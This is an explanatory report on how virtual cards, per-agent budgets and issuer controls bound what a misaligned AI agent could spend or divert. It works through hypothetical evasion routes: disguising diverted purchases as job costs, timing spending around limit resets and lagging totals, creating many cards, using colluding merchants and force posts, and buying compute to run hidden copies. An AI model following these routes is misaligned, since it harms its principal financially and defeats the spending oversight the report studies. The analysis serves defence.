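# Virtual cards and per-agent budgets as a limit on what an AI agent can spend or divert

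## How card limits work and what they are asked to contain

A virtual card is a card number that software issues without a plastic card, and a company can attach rules to it. Companies now give these cards to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out multi-step tasks for a person or company (the principal). Some of these tasks involve buying things, such as a flight, a month of a data service, or stock for a shop. The rules usually set a maximum amount and list the permitted kinds of seller, and some cards stop working after one purchase. A per-agent budget limits what one agent may spend in a period, on one card or across several.

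Companies used limits like these before AI agents existed, first to guard against careless or dishonest employees and stolen card numbers. With agents, the limits also matter because an agent may turn out to be misaligned, pursuing ends its principal did not set and would not accept. The limits on its card then put some bound on how much of the principal's money can go to those ends. How tight that bound is depends a good deal on how card payments are processed, because the card's issuer can enforce a limit only with the data it receives, and only while it can still decline the payment.

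### One purchase, from checkout to settlement

The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* lists four parties to an ordinary card payment, besides the card network: the customer, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the institution that issued the card. In the industry, the institution that issued the card is called the issuer, and the bank on the merchant's side is called the acquirer. When an AI agent makes the payment, it takes the customer's place.

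The company that sells a card for an agent may not be the card's issuer. Stripe, a payments company that offers cards for agents, is not a bank in the United States and works with licensed banks there. The card network is also a separate business. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, reports from a meeting between Mastercard officials and Federal Reserve analysts that Mastercard issues no cards and signs no contracts with merchants, but deals with the banks that do. So a company that sets a limit on its agent's card cannot control the shop through the card system. The limit takes effect when the issuer approves or declines a request for payment.

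In a sample purchase in Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, an agent buys $99 of goods from Acme Supplies, a San Francisco merchant, to fill a customer's order. The agent enters the card number at checkout. The merchant sends the amount and card details to its acquirer, which forwards them through the card network to the issuer. This message is the authorization request, and the issuer must approve or decline it. *Transaction Flow (Updated)*, a guide from the card-issuing company Lithic, explains that ISO 8583, the international standard for card messages, gives this request the type number 0100.

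According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks automatically whether the account holds enough money, whether the card is active and whether the spending rules allow the purchase. If the purchase passes all three checks, Stripe can send the request to the company's own server, which has two seconds to approve or decline it before a default setting applies. If the company has not set up such a server, the purchase is approved. The network adds little delay. Herbst-Murphy cites an average response time of 130 milliseconds from Mastercard's 2012 annual report. Two seconds is too short for a person to study a purchase, so the company must build any judgment it wants at this stage into its rules or software beforehand.

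At this point the merchant has been promised payment but hasn't received it. Stripe takes the 99 dollars out of the company's available balance and holds it. The merchant claims the money later, in a step called capture or clearing. According to Herbst-Murphy, merchants store their approved purchases and submit them in batches, typically at least once a day. Lithic explains that the claim reaches the card company as a second message, of type 0220. The network then sorts the claims by issuer and works out what each bank owes. The banks settle, and the issuer matches the claim to the earlier authorization, releases the hold and posts the final amount.

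According to Stripe's guide for agents, settlement usually comes one to two days after authorization. Hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days to capture the payment, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*. If the merchant never captures it, the authorization expires, typically after seven days at Lithic.

The amount a merchant settles for can differ from the amount the issuer approved. In another of Stripe's samples, the issuer approves $75 and the merchant settles for $92, leaving the company to dispute the other $17 within 110 days of clearing. According to Lithic, the most common reason for a higher claim is a restaurant tip, and the most common reason for a lower one is an order that ships in two parcels. Mastercard also warns developers that some transactions, called force posts, clear with no prior authorization. In the United States, a single message both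 authorizes and clears a purchase made with a PIN, so the two amounts are the same, but Herbst-Murphy classifies internet purchases as two-message transactions. When an agent shops online, then, the limit applies to the amount authorized, and the principal may be charged more when the purchase clears.

### Four controls and the fields they read

Four controls are common across card products. An amount limit declines any single purchase above a set sum. A merchant-category lock approves or declines purchases by type of business. A velocity limit caps the number or total value of purchases in a period, and a single-use rule deactivates the card after its first approved purchase. *Data Elements*, a reference table from the payment processor Galileo, lists the numbered fields of an authorization request on the Mastercard and Visa networks. The table does not list controls, so the pairing of controls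 with fields below is an inference from the data each control requires.

| Control | Field in the authorization request | What the issuer must supply itself |
|---|---|---|
| Amount limit | 4 (transaction amount) or 6 (billing amount) | The ceiling |
| Merchant-category lock | 18 (merchant category code) | The list of permitted or blocked codes |
| Velocity limit | 2 (card number), with 4 or 6 for value | A running total or count for the period |
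| Single use | 2 (card number) | A count of earlier purchases, or the card's status |

An amount limit is the simplest of these. It compares the price with the limit, and the only complication is currency. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes limits set in the card's currency, with foreign prices converted before the comparison.

The merchant category code, or MCC, is a four-digit code for a merchant's type of business. Acme Supplies carries 5045, the code for computers, computer equipment and software. The merchant's bank assigns the code based on the merchant's main line of trade, and every sale the merchant makes under that code carries it, regardless of what is bought. An issuer can lock a card to certain codes; Stripe's example is a travel agent's card that works only at airlines and hotels. Some issuers can also lock a card to a single seller, using the merchant identifier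 in field 42. Checkout.com's *Card controls* offers this, and Stripe offers it in private preview.

Galileo's list has no field for a card's past spending or number of uses, so the issuer must keep its own records to enforce a velocity limit. Checkout.com defines velocity as how much a card can spend within a given timeframe, and gives an example that also restricts merchant type, with a limit of 500 euros a month at food businesses. Stripe describes its spending totals as best-effort, and a purchase can take up to 30 seconds to appear in them. Its date-based periods start at midnight UTC, so a daily limit applies to a calendar day rather than to any 24 hours. Under Stripe's default limit of 500 dollars a day, which applies when a company sets no limit, a card could be charged 1,000 dollars within a few minutes either side of midnight.

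A single-use card limits how many purchases an agent can make. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes cards that are canceled after one approved authorization above one dollar; declined attempts do not count. Unless the card also has an amount limit, the size of that purchase is limited only by whatever default the issuer applies.

For an ordinary purchase, the request also has no field for what the customer bought or why. Galileo's list has exceptions for special programs, such as fuel details on fleet cards, but for a general-purpose card the issuer receives a price, a seller and a type of business. Stripe lets a company attach notes to a card at the start, such as the order number and the one supplier the agent should use. It sends these notes back with every request, so the company's server can check the seller's name against the intended one. This makes it easier to catch a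 purchase from the wrong seller, but it doesn't help if the agent buys the wrong goods from the intended seller, because the notes record only what the company expected.

### From purchase cards to agent cards

The earlier form of this arrangement is the corporate purchase card, which lets employees buy routine supplies without sending each order through a purchasing department. Employers gave up some advance approval and relied instead on limits and later review of the statements. Merchant category codes became a standard tool because they let employers block purchases from whole types of business through the authorization system.

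Spend-management platforms such as Emburse then made the rules more specific and quicker to change. Emburse's help page *Spending Restrictions* describes budgets that a manager applies to a single card for a chosen period or for chosen days of the week. Its examples include a $50 daily limit that applies regardless of the card's larger budget, and a $500 limit on any one transaction.

In 2026, companies began offering cards with these controls specifically for AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports the launch of agent cards by Mercury, a financial company whose customers are mostly entrepreneurs. A human creates the card, and the company sets the budget, eligible merchants and categories. The agent can then make purchases without approval for each one, but it cannot raise its own limit. Ramp, a corporate-card company, issues comparable cards through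 a partnership with Visa. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers had already been giving agents ordinary virtual cards, so some agents presumably still use cards with rules written for employees.

An agent's card simply declines a purchase over its limit, though the agent can usually message the human who controls that limit. PYMNTS argues that an agent has less freedom than an employee because an employee can ask for an exception, but an agent that can send such a message may be able to ask for one too.

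### Misuse of granted authority

Much of card security is meant to keep outsiders from spending. The merchant collects the billing address and the card's security code, and the issuer checks both. Fraud models score each purchase for signs that a stranger has the card number. Stripe tells its customers to treat a low risk score with a matching address and code as a signal to approve the purchase.

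A misaligned agent passes these tests because its principal gave it the correct card number, address and code. It has delegated authority, meaning permission to spend the principal's money within stated limits. The harm to measure is diversion, the use of that money or credit for ends other than the principal's. Such an agent is more like an employee who buys private goods on a company card than a thief with a stolen number, so audits of purchase cards are better evidence about agents than statistics on card theft.

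Without identity checks to rely on, the principal is left with the limits themselves and someone's later review of the charges. Stripe's guide suggests having agents do part of that review by scanning recent transactions, flagging unfamiliar sellers and freezing the card. This could lead to much earlier discovery, but it could also have no effect if the reviewer is the agent that did the spending or a copy of the same model with the same fault.

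Such an agent might want money because money is likely to help with almost any goal. The argument that agents with very different aims would have reason to acquire some of the same resources is known in AI safety as instrumental convergence. An agent that wanted to keep running where its principal couldn't see it, or to run more copies of itself, would need its own computing power, which money can buy. Money also buys online services, such as storage and access to other AI models. An AI agent has no body or legal identity, but it could pay freelancers to do physical errands and paperwork.

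By this argument, money would be useful to a misaligned agent, but whether any particular agent would seek it is an empirical question. The sums on a single card are also modest. At an assumed price of three dollars an hour for one rented AI chip, Stripe's default daily limit of 500 dollars buys about 167 hours, or roughly a week, which is far too little to train a large model but might keep a small program running. A company with a hundred agents on that default has 50,000 dollars a day exposed, unless it also caps the total. Adding up the limits makes more sense for agents than for employees, because a hundred agents that run on one model may share a flaw, while a hundred employees would rarely all turn dishonest in the same week.

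### An accounting of diverted value

The accounting that follows is the report's own construction. It does not come from the card industry or from AI research.

*Diverted value ≤ (S × L × C) + U*

S is the amount, in dollars, that can be spent before detection. L is the share of S that can pass as legitimate. C is the share of value left after a permitted purchase is converted into something that can be spent freely, such as cash or stored value. U is whatever the agent can reach that no card limit covers.

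Stripe's guide gives sample card limits of 100 dollars a purchase and 1,000 dollars a month. The other figures in this example are invented. If a bookkeeper reads each month's statement in the middle of the following month, the agent has had access to two monthly allowances by then, so S is 2,000 dollars, twice the card's monthly limit. S also includes any charges that settle above the authorized amount, because the card pays them.

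The agent has to keep doing its job, or the principal will notice that goods are missing. Suppose the agent could divert 30 percent of the spending and the bookkeeper would still take it for a cost of the job. L is then 0.3, and the agent can divert 600 dollars. If it wants the purchases for their own sake, as it might with computing time, C is 1 and it keeps the full 600 dollars in value. If it needs money and loses half the value converting the purchases to cash, C is 0.5 and it ends up with 300 dollars.

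Suppose finally that the agent can also run up 400 dollars of usage on a cloud account that bills at the end of the month. No card rule applies to that usage when it happens, so it goes into U. The agent's total gain is then 700 dollars, and the card limit governs less than half of it. The principal loses 1,000 dollars, because the 300 dollars lost in conversion were also the principal's. An accountant would care most about the loss, but the gain is the better figure for judging what a misaligned agent could do next.

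The factors also affect one another, so multiplying typical values can understate the bound. An agent that did not mind being discovered could spend a whole month's allowance in one afternoon, in ten purchases of 100 dollars. S falls to 1,000, but the charges have to pass only the automatic checks and not the bookkeeper's review, so L might be 0.9. With the same loss in conversion, the card yields 450 dollars, more than the 300 from the patient course. The bound has to use whichever course gives the agent the most.

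A tighter velocity limit reduces the yield of the afternoon spree much more than that of the patient course. Under Emburse's limit of 50 dollars a day, the spree yields about 22 dollars if someone notices by evening, while the patient course still yields about 262. Thirty days at 50 dollars come to 1,500, so the agent can still spend its whole allowance of 1,000 in the first month. The 15 days of the second month allow another 750, so S falls only from 2,000 to 1,750.

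## Single-use agent cards from Ramp and Stripe

The agent in the bookkeeper example kept one card for months. Ramp and Stripe also offer cards that work for a single purchase, so a number that leaks from an agent's logs or a merchant's database soon becomes useless. Each card tightly limits spending on its own purchase, but an agent that shops regularly needs a new card each time, so any limit on its total spending has to be set at a level above the individual card.

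### Ramp's agent cards

Ramp generates an agent card at the moment of purchase. According to Ramp's *Cards*, this card, unlike the company's ordinary virtual and physical cards, covers one merchant and one amount, and Ramp issues it through Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's program for payments by AI agents. The card number stops working after its first authorization or after 12 hours, whichever comes first, according to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, a guide from June 2026.

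Suppose an agent has to buy $240 of printer supplies. Following Ramp's *Agent Card Checkout*, it first checks that the cart holds only the intended items and that the total includes tax and shipping. It then looks up which funds it can use. A fund is a spending balance that a company sets aside for some purpose, such as the travel fund in Ramp's *What are funds and how do they work?*, which has a limit of $3,000 a month. The agent picks a fund and asks Ramp for a card. Ramp's *Agent Tools* requires the request to include the fund; the merchant's name, web address and country; the amount and currency; and a written rationale. Ramp returns the card details, and the agent enters them at checkout. Afterwards, it fills in the memo and accounting category and attaches the receipt if it can.

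The agent specifies the merchant and the amount, which matters a lot if the agent is the risk. Once Ramp has issued a card for $240 at the supplies shop, the shop can't get approval for $300 or for a second charge next month, and a thief can't use the number elsewhere. But the agent could have asked for $400 at another shop. Whether Ramp would have issued that card depends largely on the fund.

Ramp lets a company cap each expense on a fund, allow or block merchants and categories, and set a date when the fund locks. If the supplies fund allows $3,000 a month and $300 per expense, no single card exposes more than $300, but the agent can request ten cards and spend the whole $3,000. If the company also makes the supplies shop the only allowed merchant, the agent can spend the money only there.

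The agent may also have more than one fund to draw on, because it normally acts as the person who connected it to Ramp, with that person's cards, funds and permissions. Ramp's *Payments* describes separate identities for agents as optional and in limited early access. An office manager who connects an agent to buy supplies, and who also holds a $5,000 monthly travel fund, may therefore have exposed $8,000 a month. The agent's access also outlasts its cards. Ramp says a session that can make purchases on its command-line tool expires 24 hours after its last use, so an agent that uses it every day can keep requesting cards. Ramp applies a default limit to agent cards, which a company can ask it to raise.

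### What Ramp blocks for agents

Ramp declines agent purchases under 13 merchant category codes, even if the fund allows them. Four of the codes cover merchandise and services from financial institutions (6012), quasi-cash (6051), securities brokers (6211) and betting (7995). Quasi-cash includes money orders and foreign currency, which a buyer can easily turn back into money. The other nine cover computer network and information services (4816), digital games, pharmacies, drug wholesalers, cigar stores, dating services and three kinds of direct marketing. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions*, from July 2026, lists the same 13.

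In the accounting above, blocking the financial codes affects C, the share of value that survives conversion, because it blocks the most direct ways to turn a card into money. Blocking code 4816 might also keep an agent from buying some online services for its own use. Much of the rest of the list seems to cover trades where card companies expect fraud and disputes, and probably has little to do with worries about misaligned agents. The list leaves out 5045, Acme Supplies' code for computers and software, so a company that wants to keep its agent away from such sellers has to block them on the fund.

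Ramp's agent cards also can't serve as a card on file, which a merchant keeps and charges again without the customer present. Ramp notes that this affects subscriptions, recurring billing and metered AI use. An agent could still pay once for a fixed amount of computing, if the seller's code allows it, but it couldn't use one of these cards to keep a service running as the monthly bill grew. This may be Ramp's most useful restriction against a misaligned agent, but it may be temporary, since Ramp plans to add card-on-file payments. The cards also don't support 3-D Secure, an extra identity check at online checkouts, which affects purchases in places including Britain, the European Economic Area, India, Japan and Australia. Ramp plans to add that as well.

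In later documents, the card itself changes less than what surrounds it. Ramp's developer index from August 2026 still describes a single-use number for one merchant with a capped amount. It also mentions agent cards with a monthly limit, presumably the fund's limit.

By October, Ramp also offered agents two ways to pay without a browser checkout. One is Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol, where the fund's controls still apply. The other is x402, where a seller's server responds to a request by asking for payment, and the agent pays from a wallet that the company has funded separately. Ramp warns that card and fund controls may not work the same way for x402 payments, so the wallet's balance counts toward U, the amount that no card limit covers.

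An agent can also increase that wallet's balance, using a Ramp tool that transfers money into it from the company's checking account. The transfer can't be reversed. In the tool's description, Ramp instructs the agent to confirm the account and amount with the user first. Ramp similarly instructs agents at checkout to seek fresh approval unless the customer has already approved that exact merchant, purpose, total, currency and fund. A misaligned agent might not follow these instructions, so a company that wants a bound on such an agent should count only the limits that Ramp's own systems enforce.

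### Stripe's limits on cards and cardholders

At Stripe, the company using the agent usually sets the terms of a single-use card, rather than the agent. The company creates a virtual card and chooses how many payments it can make before Stripe cancels it. Stripe allows any number, and a single-use card has a limit of one. Merchants often test a card with an authorization of a dollar or less that they never capture, so Stripe allows one such test without canceling a single-use card and declines the next. If the merchant later captures the test charge, the card will have made an extra payment of at most a dollar.

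Stripe's default limit of $500 a day caps only one purchase when the card is single-use. An agent that gets 20 new cards in a day could spend $10,000 without exceeding the default on any card.

The per-agent budget should therefore be set on the cardholder, the person or business entity to which Stripe attaches cards. Stripe applies a cardholder's limits across all of that cardholder's cards; its example is $3,000 a month. With one cardholder per agent, the 20 cards would together be limited to $3,000 a month. If card and cardholder limits overlap, the stricter one applies. Stripe also counts spending on a replaced card toward the new card's limits, so an agent can't get a new allowance by reporting its card lost.

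In addition to these limits, Stripe declines any single authorization over $10,000. The company can't adjust that figure, but it can ask Stripe's support staff to remove the limit. A company could accidentally leave a card with no lower limit on most purchases. For example, one of Stripe's sample settings limits a card to $40 a week at fast-food restaurants. A spending limit covers only the categories it names, and the $500 default applies only when the company has set no limits. On a plain reading, then, a card with only the fast-food limit could spend up to $10,000 in one purchase anywhere else. The company can prevent this by adding a general limit or a list of allowed categories. Its Stripe balance also limits what the card can spend.

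### When the approval server does not answer

The company's own server can apply rules that the card can't. Stripe suggests checking that the seller matches the task, that the price fits the order, and that the agent hasn't attempted an unusual number of purchases in a short time.

If the server misses its two-second deadline, the company's default setting either approves or declines the purchase. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes Autopilot, a feature in public preview that uses predefined rules to decide when the company's server is down or sends an invalid reply. Stripe warns companies that a run of approvals doesn't show their server is working, because Autopilot may have approved the purchases instead.

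Declining on timeout is safer, but it causes some purchases to fail. Approving on timeout keeps the agent working, but the company's own checks don't apply when its server fails to respond in time. Stripe's spending controls still limit the damage, because Stripe applies them before it contacts the server. Suppose a card has limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month, and the company relies on its server to check the supplier's name. During an outage, an agent could buy from the wrong supplier, but it couldn't spend more than $100 at a time or roughly $1,000 in the month.

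Those controls can also weaken in the rarer case that the card network can't reach Stripe. Companies with their own dedicated range of card numbers can let the network approve or decline purchases when that happens. If the network approves a purchase that Stripe declined, Stripe tells the company to treat it as approved. Stripe holds no funds for the purchase, but the merchant may still collect payment.

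### How far totals can exceed the budget

The word "roughly" is there because a monthly limit depends on Stripe's running total, which can be up to 30 seconds behind.

An agent using the card with both limits could exceed its budget by making a $100 purchase every ten seconds. If each purchase takes the full 30 seconds to enter the total, the total always excludes the latest two. The card then approves twelve purchases instead of ten, and the agent spends $1,200, 20 percent over budget. Without the $100 limit, the overrun could be much larger, since three purchases of $1,000 could each be approved while the total is still zero. The agent can do this only once a month, because the total soon catches up and the card declines everything until the next period. Fraud checks might also stop such a burst. However, the totals are updated on a best-effort basis, so the delay could exceed 30 seconds.

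A limit on each purchase keeps this overrun small. A company could also have its approval server track the running total itself and handle one request at a time, which would remove most of the delay. Lithic's *Spend Limits* describes Lithic's totals as "eventually consistent", meaning they become correct after a while and spending may exceed the limit in edge cases. It gives no maximum delay.

Issuers also define a month differently. Ramp's monthly funds reset at midnight UTC on the first of the month. Stripe's date-based periods also begin at midnight UTC, although its guide for agents uses the term "rolling period". Lithic does use a rolling period. When a purchase comes in, it adds up spending from about the last 25 days, which it describes as a calendar month with six days of padding.

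The table shows what an agent could spend under a nominal limit of $1,000 a month if it used each allowance at the worst possible time. It assumes that Stripe's months begin on the first and that totals are exact.

| Rule | Most in 24 hours | Most in 30 days | Most in a calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar month (Ramp, Stripe) | $2,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| About 25 days, rolling (Lithic) | $1,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 |

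Under the calendar rule, an agent could spend the $2,000 by using one allowance just before midnight at the end of a month and another just after, as with Stripe's daily limit. It could spend the $3,000 only around February, by using one allowance late on January 31, one during February and one early on March 1. Over a whole year, the calendar rule allows no extra spending, because the agent gets twelve allowances however it times its purchases.

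Lithic's rule prevents the midnight doubling but renews the allowance every 25 days, so 15 allowances fit into a year instead of the 12 that "monthly" suggests. It works better than the other rule against an agent that spends everything at once, but worse against one that diverts a little for a long time. If a bookkeeper reads January's statement in mid-February, S is $2,000 under both rules.

Lithic restores refunded amounts to a lifetime limit but not to a monthly one. An agent with a monthly limit of $1,000 that buys something for $900 and returns it therefore has only $100 left to spend.

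For a job with a known cost, a company can avoid the problem of windows by using a Ramp fund that never resets and that locks when spending reaches the limit. An agent with a $1,000 fund of this kind can spend at most $1,000 in total, unless someone raises the limit.

### What the card cannot judge

A single-use card is most effective at preventing reuse. It also limits the amount at authorization, though a merchant may still capture more later, and Ramp's version restricts the purchase to one merchant. These limits protect well against thieves and against merchants that try to charge again. They also reduce the damage from an agent's honest mistakes at checkout, such as paying twice.

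None of them tests whether the purchase serves the principal. Ramp's required rationale comes closest, but the agent writes it, along with the memo, and picks the accounting category that a reviewer later reads. The merchant's receipt is better evidence because it comes from someone else. In July 2026, however, agents that used Ramp through a chat connection couldn't pass receipt images to it, so someone had to upload them another way.

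Single-use cards therefore have little effect on L, the share of spending that can pass as legitimate. If an agent can pass off 30 percent of its spending as part of the job, it can divert $900 a month from a $3,000 monthly fund, whether it uses ten $300 cards or one card all month.

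## Charges that arrive after the limit was checked

In Stripe's sample purchase, the issuer approves $75 and the merchant later claims $92. According to Stripe, spending controls, the company's approval server and the card's status have no effect on this later claim, called a capture, so a company could cap the card at $75, freeze it an hour after the purchase and still pay $92.

The arrangement protects merchants, who often hand over goods or begin work as soon as the issuer approves. Other companies that run card programs have no more control than Stripe does. After approval, Synctera can decide only whether to accept a merchant's request to raise or lower the amount. Galileo's *Force-Post Simulation* describes an obligation to post every settlement, even one with no matching authorization.

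How much more a misaligned agent can spend or divert through these charges depends on who has to act for them to happen. In the table, canceled cards include single-use cards that have already been used.

| Charge | Who must act | Does canceling the card stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tip or fee added later | The merchant, often with the buyer's agreement | No |
| Other capture above the approved amount | The merchant | No |
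| Capture weeks after approval | The merchant | No |
| Force post | The merchant | No |
| Offline purchase | A merchant whose terminal has no connection | No |
| Approval by the network during an outage | The network, under settings made beforehand | Not reliably |
| Recurring charge | The merchant, which requests a new authorization | Yes |

### Tips, fees and larger claims

Visa and Mastercard let some merchants charge more than the issuer approved without requesting a new approval. Lithic's *Hold Adjustment Rules* lists the allowances for consumer cards in the United States. On Visa, restaurants may charge 30 percent more than the approved amount, and bars, taxis and hairdressers may charge 20 percent more. Mastercard allows 30 percent for tips, including tips on restaurant orders where the card isn't present, such as those an agent could place online. On either network, a $1 approval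 at an automated fuel pump can become a charge of up to $175. The allowances vary by region and type of card, so those for a company's cards may differ.

An agent limited to $100 per purchase could therefore order $100 of food and leave the company owing $130. If it placed ten such orders in one day, before any of them settled, the company would owe $1,300 despite a $1,000 monthly limit. Orders spread over the month would exceed the limit by much less, because Stripe and Lithic count both authorized and settled amounts toward a card's limit. If each order settled before the next was placed, seven would use up $910, and a last order of $90 would settle at $117, for a total of $1,027.

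Besides tips, Stripe mentions suppliers that ship part of an order but charge for all of it, and merchants that process the wrong amount. Hotels often ask for approval of extra charges. In one of Stripe's examples, a hotel holds $100 and then requests another $20 for room service, and the company's server can decline the second request. If the hotel skips that request and charges $120, the company pays and has to dispute the difference afterwards.

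### Late claims and frozen cards

Merchants claim their money some time after a purchase, up to 31 days later for hotels, airlines and car rental companies. This delay matters most once someone has noticed a problem. If an agent makes ten $100 purchases in an afternoon and the company freezes the card that evening, the freeze prevents further purchases, but all ten merchants can still collect.

According to Stripe's *Issuing disputes*, the company also can't dispute a charge until the merchant captures it, and the merchant's side decides whether to reverse an authorization. The company can ask each seller to cancel, which might work for a parcel that hasn't shipped but probably not for computing time the agent has already used.

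A merchant can also claim the money after the issuer has released the hold. Lithic's *Expiring Authorizations* gives a release time of seven days for most purchases, 14 for most Mastercard pre-authorizations and 30 for car rentals. Lithic can't reject a claim that arrives later, although the company may be able to dispute it. Once the hold is released, the money is available to spend again. If a $400 hold expires on an account containing $1,000, an agent could spend the full $1,000, provided its limits allow that. A late claim for the $400 would then leave the account $400 short.

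### Force posts and offline purchases

Lithic tells customers that its spend limits can't block force posts, which are charges posted without authorization. They are possible because card payments don't technically need authorization, according to *Card payment lifecycle*, a guide from Increase, another company that issues cards. Lithic's *Transaction Flow* says a force post can exceed the cardholder's balance with no chance to decline it, and can be a sign of bad behavior by the merchant.

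Single-use cards have the same weakness. In an example from Stripe, the card is cancelled after a $15 purchase, but the merchant then force posts another $5, so the company pays $20 on a card meant for one payment. If the force post comes first, it counts as the card's one payment, and Stripe cancels the card only after the money has gone.

Procurify, which sells purchasing software and provides cards through Stripe, warns customers that a merchant may capture a payment even after it was declined. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)* explains that customers can't block these charges because some are legitimate. Its example is a purchase on a plane, where the terminal usually has no internet connection and sends the transaction after landing. If the charge leaves the card with a negative balance, the customer can close the card, which alerts an administrator to the overspending,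 or add money before closing it. An AI agent can't present a card in person, so offline purchases matter mainly when a person uses the same card.

The guidance from Stripe, Lithic and Procurify gives no figure for how common force posts are. *Force Captures*, by the small card issuer SFx, describes them as "not common" and recommends investigating merchants that use them. SFx also reports that Visa considers them valid and has confirmed that it won't turn them off. One issuer's impression is weak evidence of frequency, so their importance has to be judged mainly by what a merchant would need to do to submit one.

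### Outages and subscriptions

When an issuer doesn't answer in time, the card network stands in and decides whether to approve the purchase. For most of Lithic's customers, the network declines it. Some larger customers may be able to have the network approve purchases instead, but Lithic warns that the network may then approve a purchase the customer's own server has just declined. Mastercard offers issuers a tool for setting their own stand-in rules for events such as planned maintenance and cyberattacks.

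Stripe (2024) began recording authorizations that the network had answered during a Stripe outage, so a company can at least find these purchases afterwards. An agent would benefit only if it were shopping during an outage, which it normally couldn't cause. A company can prevent most of these purchases by having the network decline authorizations during an outage.

A merchant requests a new authorization for each subscription payment, so the card's limits apply each time. The expiry date is less useful as a limit, because Stripe permits recurring authorizations on expired cards. If a company lets an agent's card expire, it could keep paying for a service, perhaps one the agent ordered for itself, until someone cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder. This doesn't happen with a single-use card that has already been used.

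### How much an agent could gain

Most of the extra money goes to the merchant, and a misaligned agent gains only if it gets something in return. A $30 tip raises the principal's loss by $30 but gives the agent nothing it can use. If a tenth of an agent's spending goes to restaurants and every order carries the full 30 percent tip, the amount spent before detection (S) rises by 3 percent, but the agent's gain barely changes.

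A merchant that colludes with the agent could exceed the limit by much more. It could force post $5,000 to a card with a $1,000 limit and share the proceeds. The company's loss would depend on how soon someone noticed and whether a dispute succeeded. But the merchant would need an account with an acquirer and would risk losing it, since a large charge with no authorization is easy to spot and hard to defend.

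A colluding merchant might do better by charging within the limit for goods it never delivers, since those charges would look like ordinary purchases and carry valid authorizations. Force posts would suit a merchant that planned to take as much as it could and disappear. The card's normal limit is probably a better guide to the loss from a scheme meant to last.

### Margins, prepaid balances and disputes

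A company can reserve extra money for charges that often grow. Under one of Lithic's sample rules, a $50 restaurant purchase places a $65 hold, and the purchase fails if the account can't cover it. The extra $15 helps keep the account from going negative, but it doesn't tighten the agent's budget, because Lithic counts only $50 toward the card's velocity limit at authorization. To keep a restaurant bill with a full tip at about $100, the company would have to set the purchase limit at about $77. If the agent has no reason to buy meals, blocking restaurants is simpler.

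A prepaid balance restricts new purchases, but captures can still take the account below zero. Synctera can't reject a capture on an approved purchase, even if another charge has since emptied the account. According to Stripe, when a platform provides Stripe cards to its own customers, the platform's balance covers an unauthorized charge that the customer's account can't. A prepaid balance is therefore not quite a hard cap, though it still prevents most overspending.

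Disputes can recover some of the rest. Stripe's *Dispute reasons* limits a claim for an excessive capture to the excess, so the company in the sample purchase could reclaim $17 but not $92. Merchants in some categories are allowed to capture a certain amount more than was authorized, and the card networks exclude some categories from authorization disputes. The company can make only one submission, and the process typically takes 30 to 90 days.

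A dispute over a missing or exceeded authorization has a shorter deadline than Stripe's general 110 days. It must reach Visa within 65 days of the transaction, or Mastercard within 80. A bookkeeper who reads January's statement in mid-February sees a January 1 charge after 45 days, in time for either network. One who reviews the whole quarter in mid-April sees it after 104 days, too late for both.

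Stripe suggests having an agent compare the authorized and settled amounts and file any dispute, but the comparison is simple enough for an ordinary daily script.

Disputes are unlikely to recover money that the agent diverted within its limits. An authorization dispute fails if the merchant can show a valid authorization. For a fraud dispute, Stripe requires the cardholder to confirm that it took no part in the purchase and that nobody it knows made it. A company that had given its agent the card would find that hard to confirm.

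## Who may create cards and raise limits

A spending limit restricts an agent only if the agent can't change it or get another card. Some products let the agent do both. An agent that can create n cards with a limit of K dollars each can spend n × K dollars. Ten cards of $500 a month allow $5,000 a month, even if the issuer enforces every $500 limit. If nothing restricts n, the only cap on the total is the money in the account.

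The company can fix this by setting a ceiling on the agent's total spending across all cards. If the ceiling is T, the agent can spend n × K or T, whichever is smaller. With a $3,000 monthly ceiling, the agent can spend at most $3,000 a month whether it has ten $500 cards or a hundred. But the ceiling also fails if the agent can raise it or open a second one.

### Four products compared

Agents use card products through an API (an interface for programs) or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside services. The table compares what an agent can do through these connections at four companies, based on Mercury's *Agent cards*, Privacy.com's *MCP Server*, Stripe's *API permissions reference* and Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026).

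| Company | Create cards | Raise card limits | Read full card numbers | Ceiling above the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Ordinary cards, but not agent cards | Not on agent cards | Only on agent cards | None described |
| Privacy.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Stripe | Yes, with the right permission | Yes, with the same permission | Yes, by API | Cardholder limit and program limit |
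| Meow | Yes, once the customer allows it | Possible by API, but unclear for agents | No | Per-agent limit and account limit |

Mercury's rules are the strictest. Only a person can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it, and customers can't turn these protections off. Mercury explains that an agent with these powers could make many cards and spend on all of them at once. A customer's exposure is therefore the sum of the limits people have set on its agent cards.

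An agent can create ordinary virtual cards at Mercury, and the ban on changing limits covers only agent cards. But the agent can't read an ordinary card's number, so it normally can't spend from one. This protection would fail if someone gave the agent the number, as some customers did before Mercury launched agent cards.

Privacy.com, a virtual-card company, offers a single connector that lets an AI assistant create a card, read its number, raise its limit and reactivate it after a pause. The spending limit is optional when the assistant creates a card. The customer signs in once to authorize access, and Privacy.com describes no further confirmation for each action. The AI application may ask the user before it runs a tool, and the customer's bank balance may stop the spending, but Privacy.com sets neither of these limits. Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, the connector's listing for Claude, names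 the same ten tools and warns that Anthropic doesn't control which tools developers offer. By contrast, the corporate-card company Brex offers a read-only MCP server, which can't create, update or delete anything.

Whether an agent can create cards at Stripe depends on how the company connects it. The general list of card methods in Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lets an agent look up cards and cardholders but not create them. Stripe gives some accounts further access that lets an agent create both. A program that calls Stripe's API directly can also create them if its key has the right permissions.

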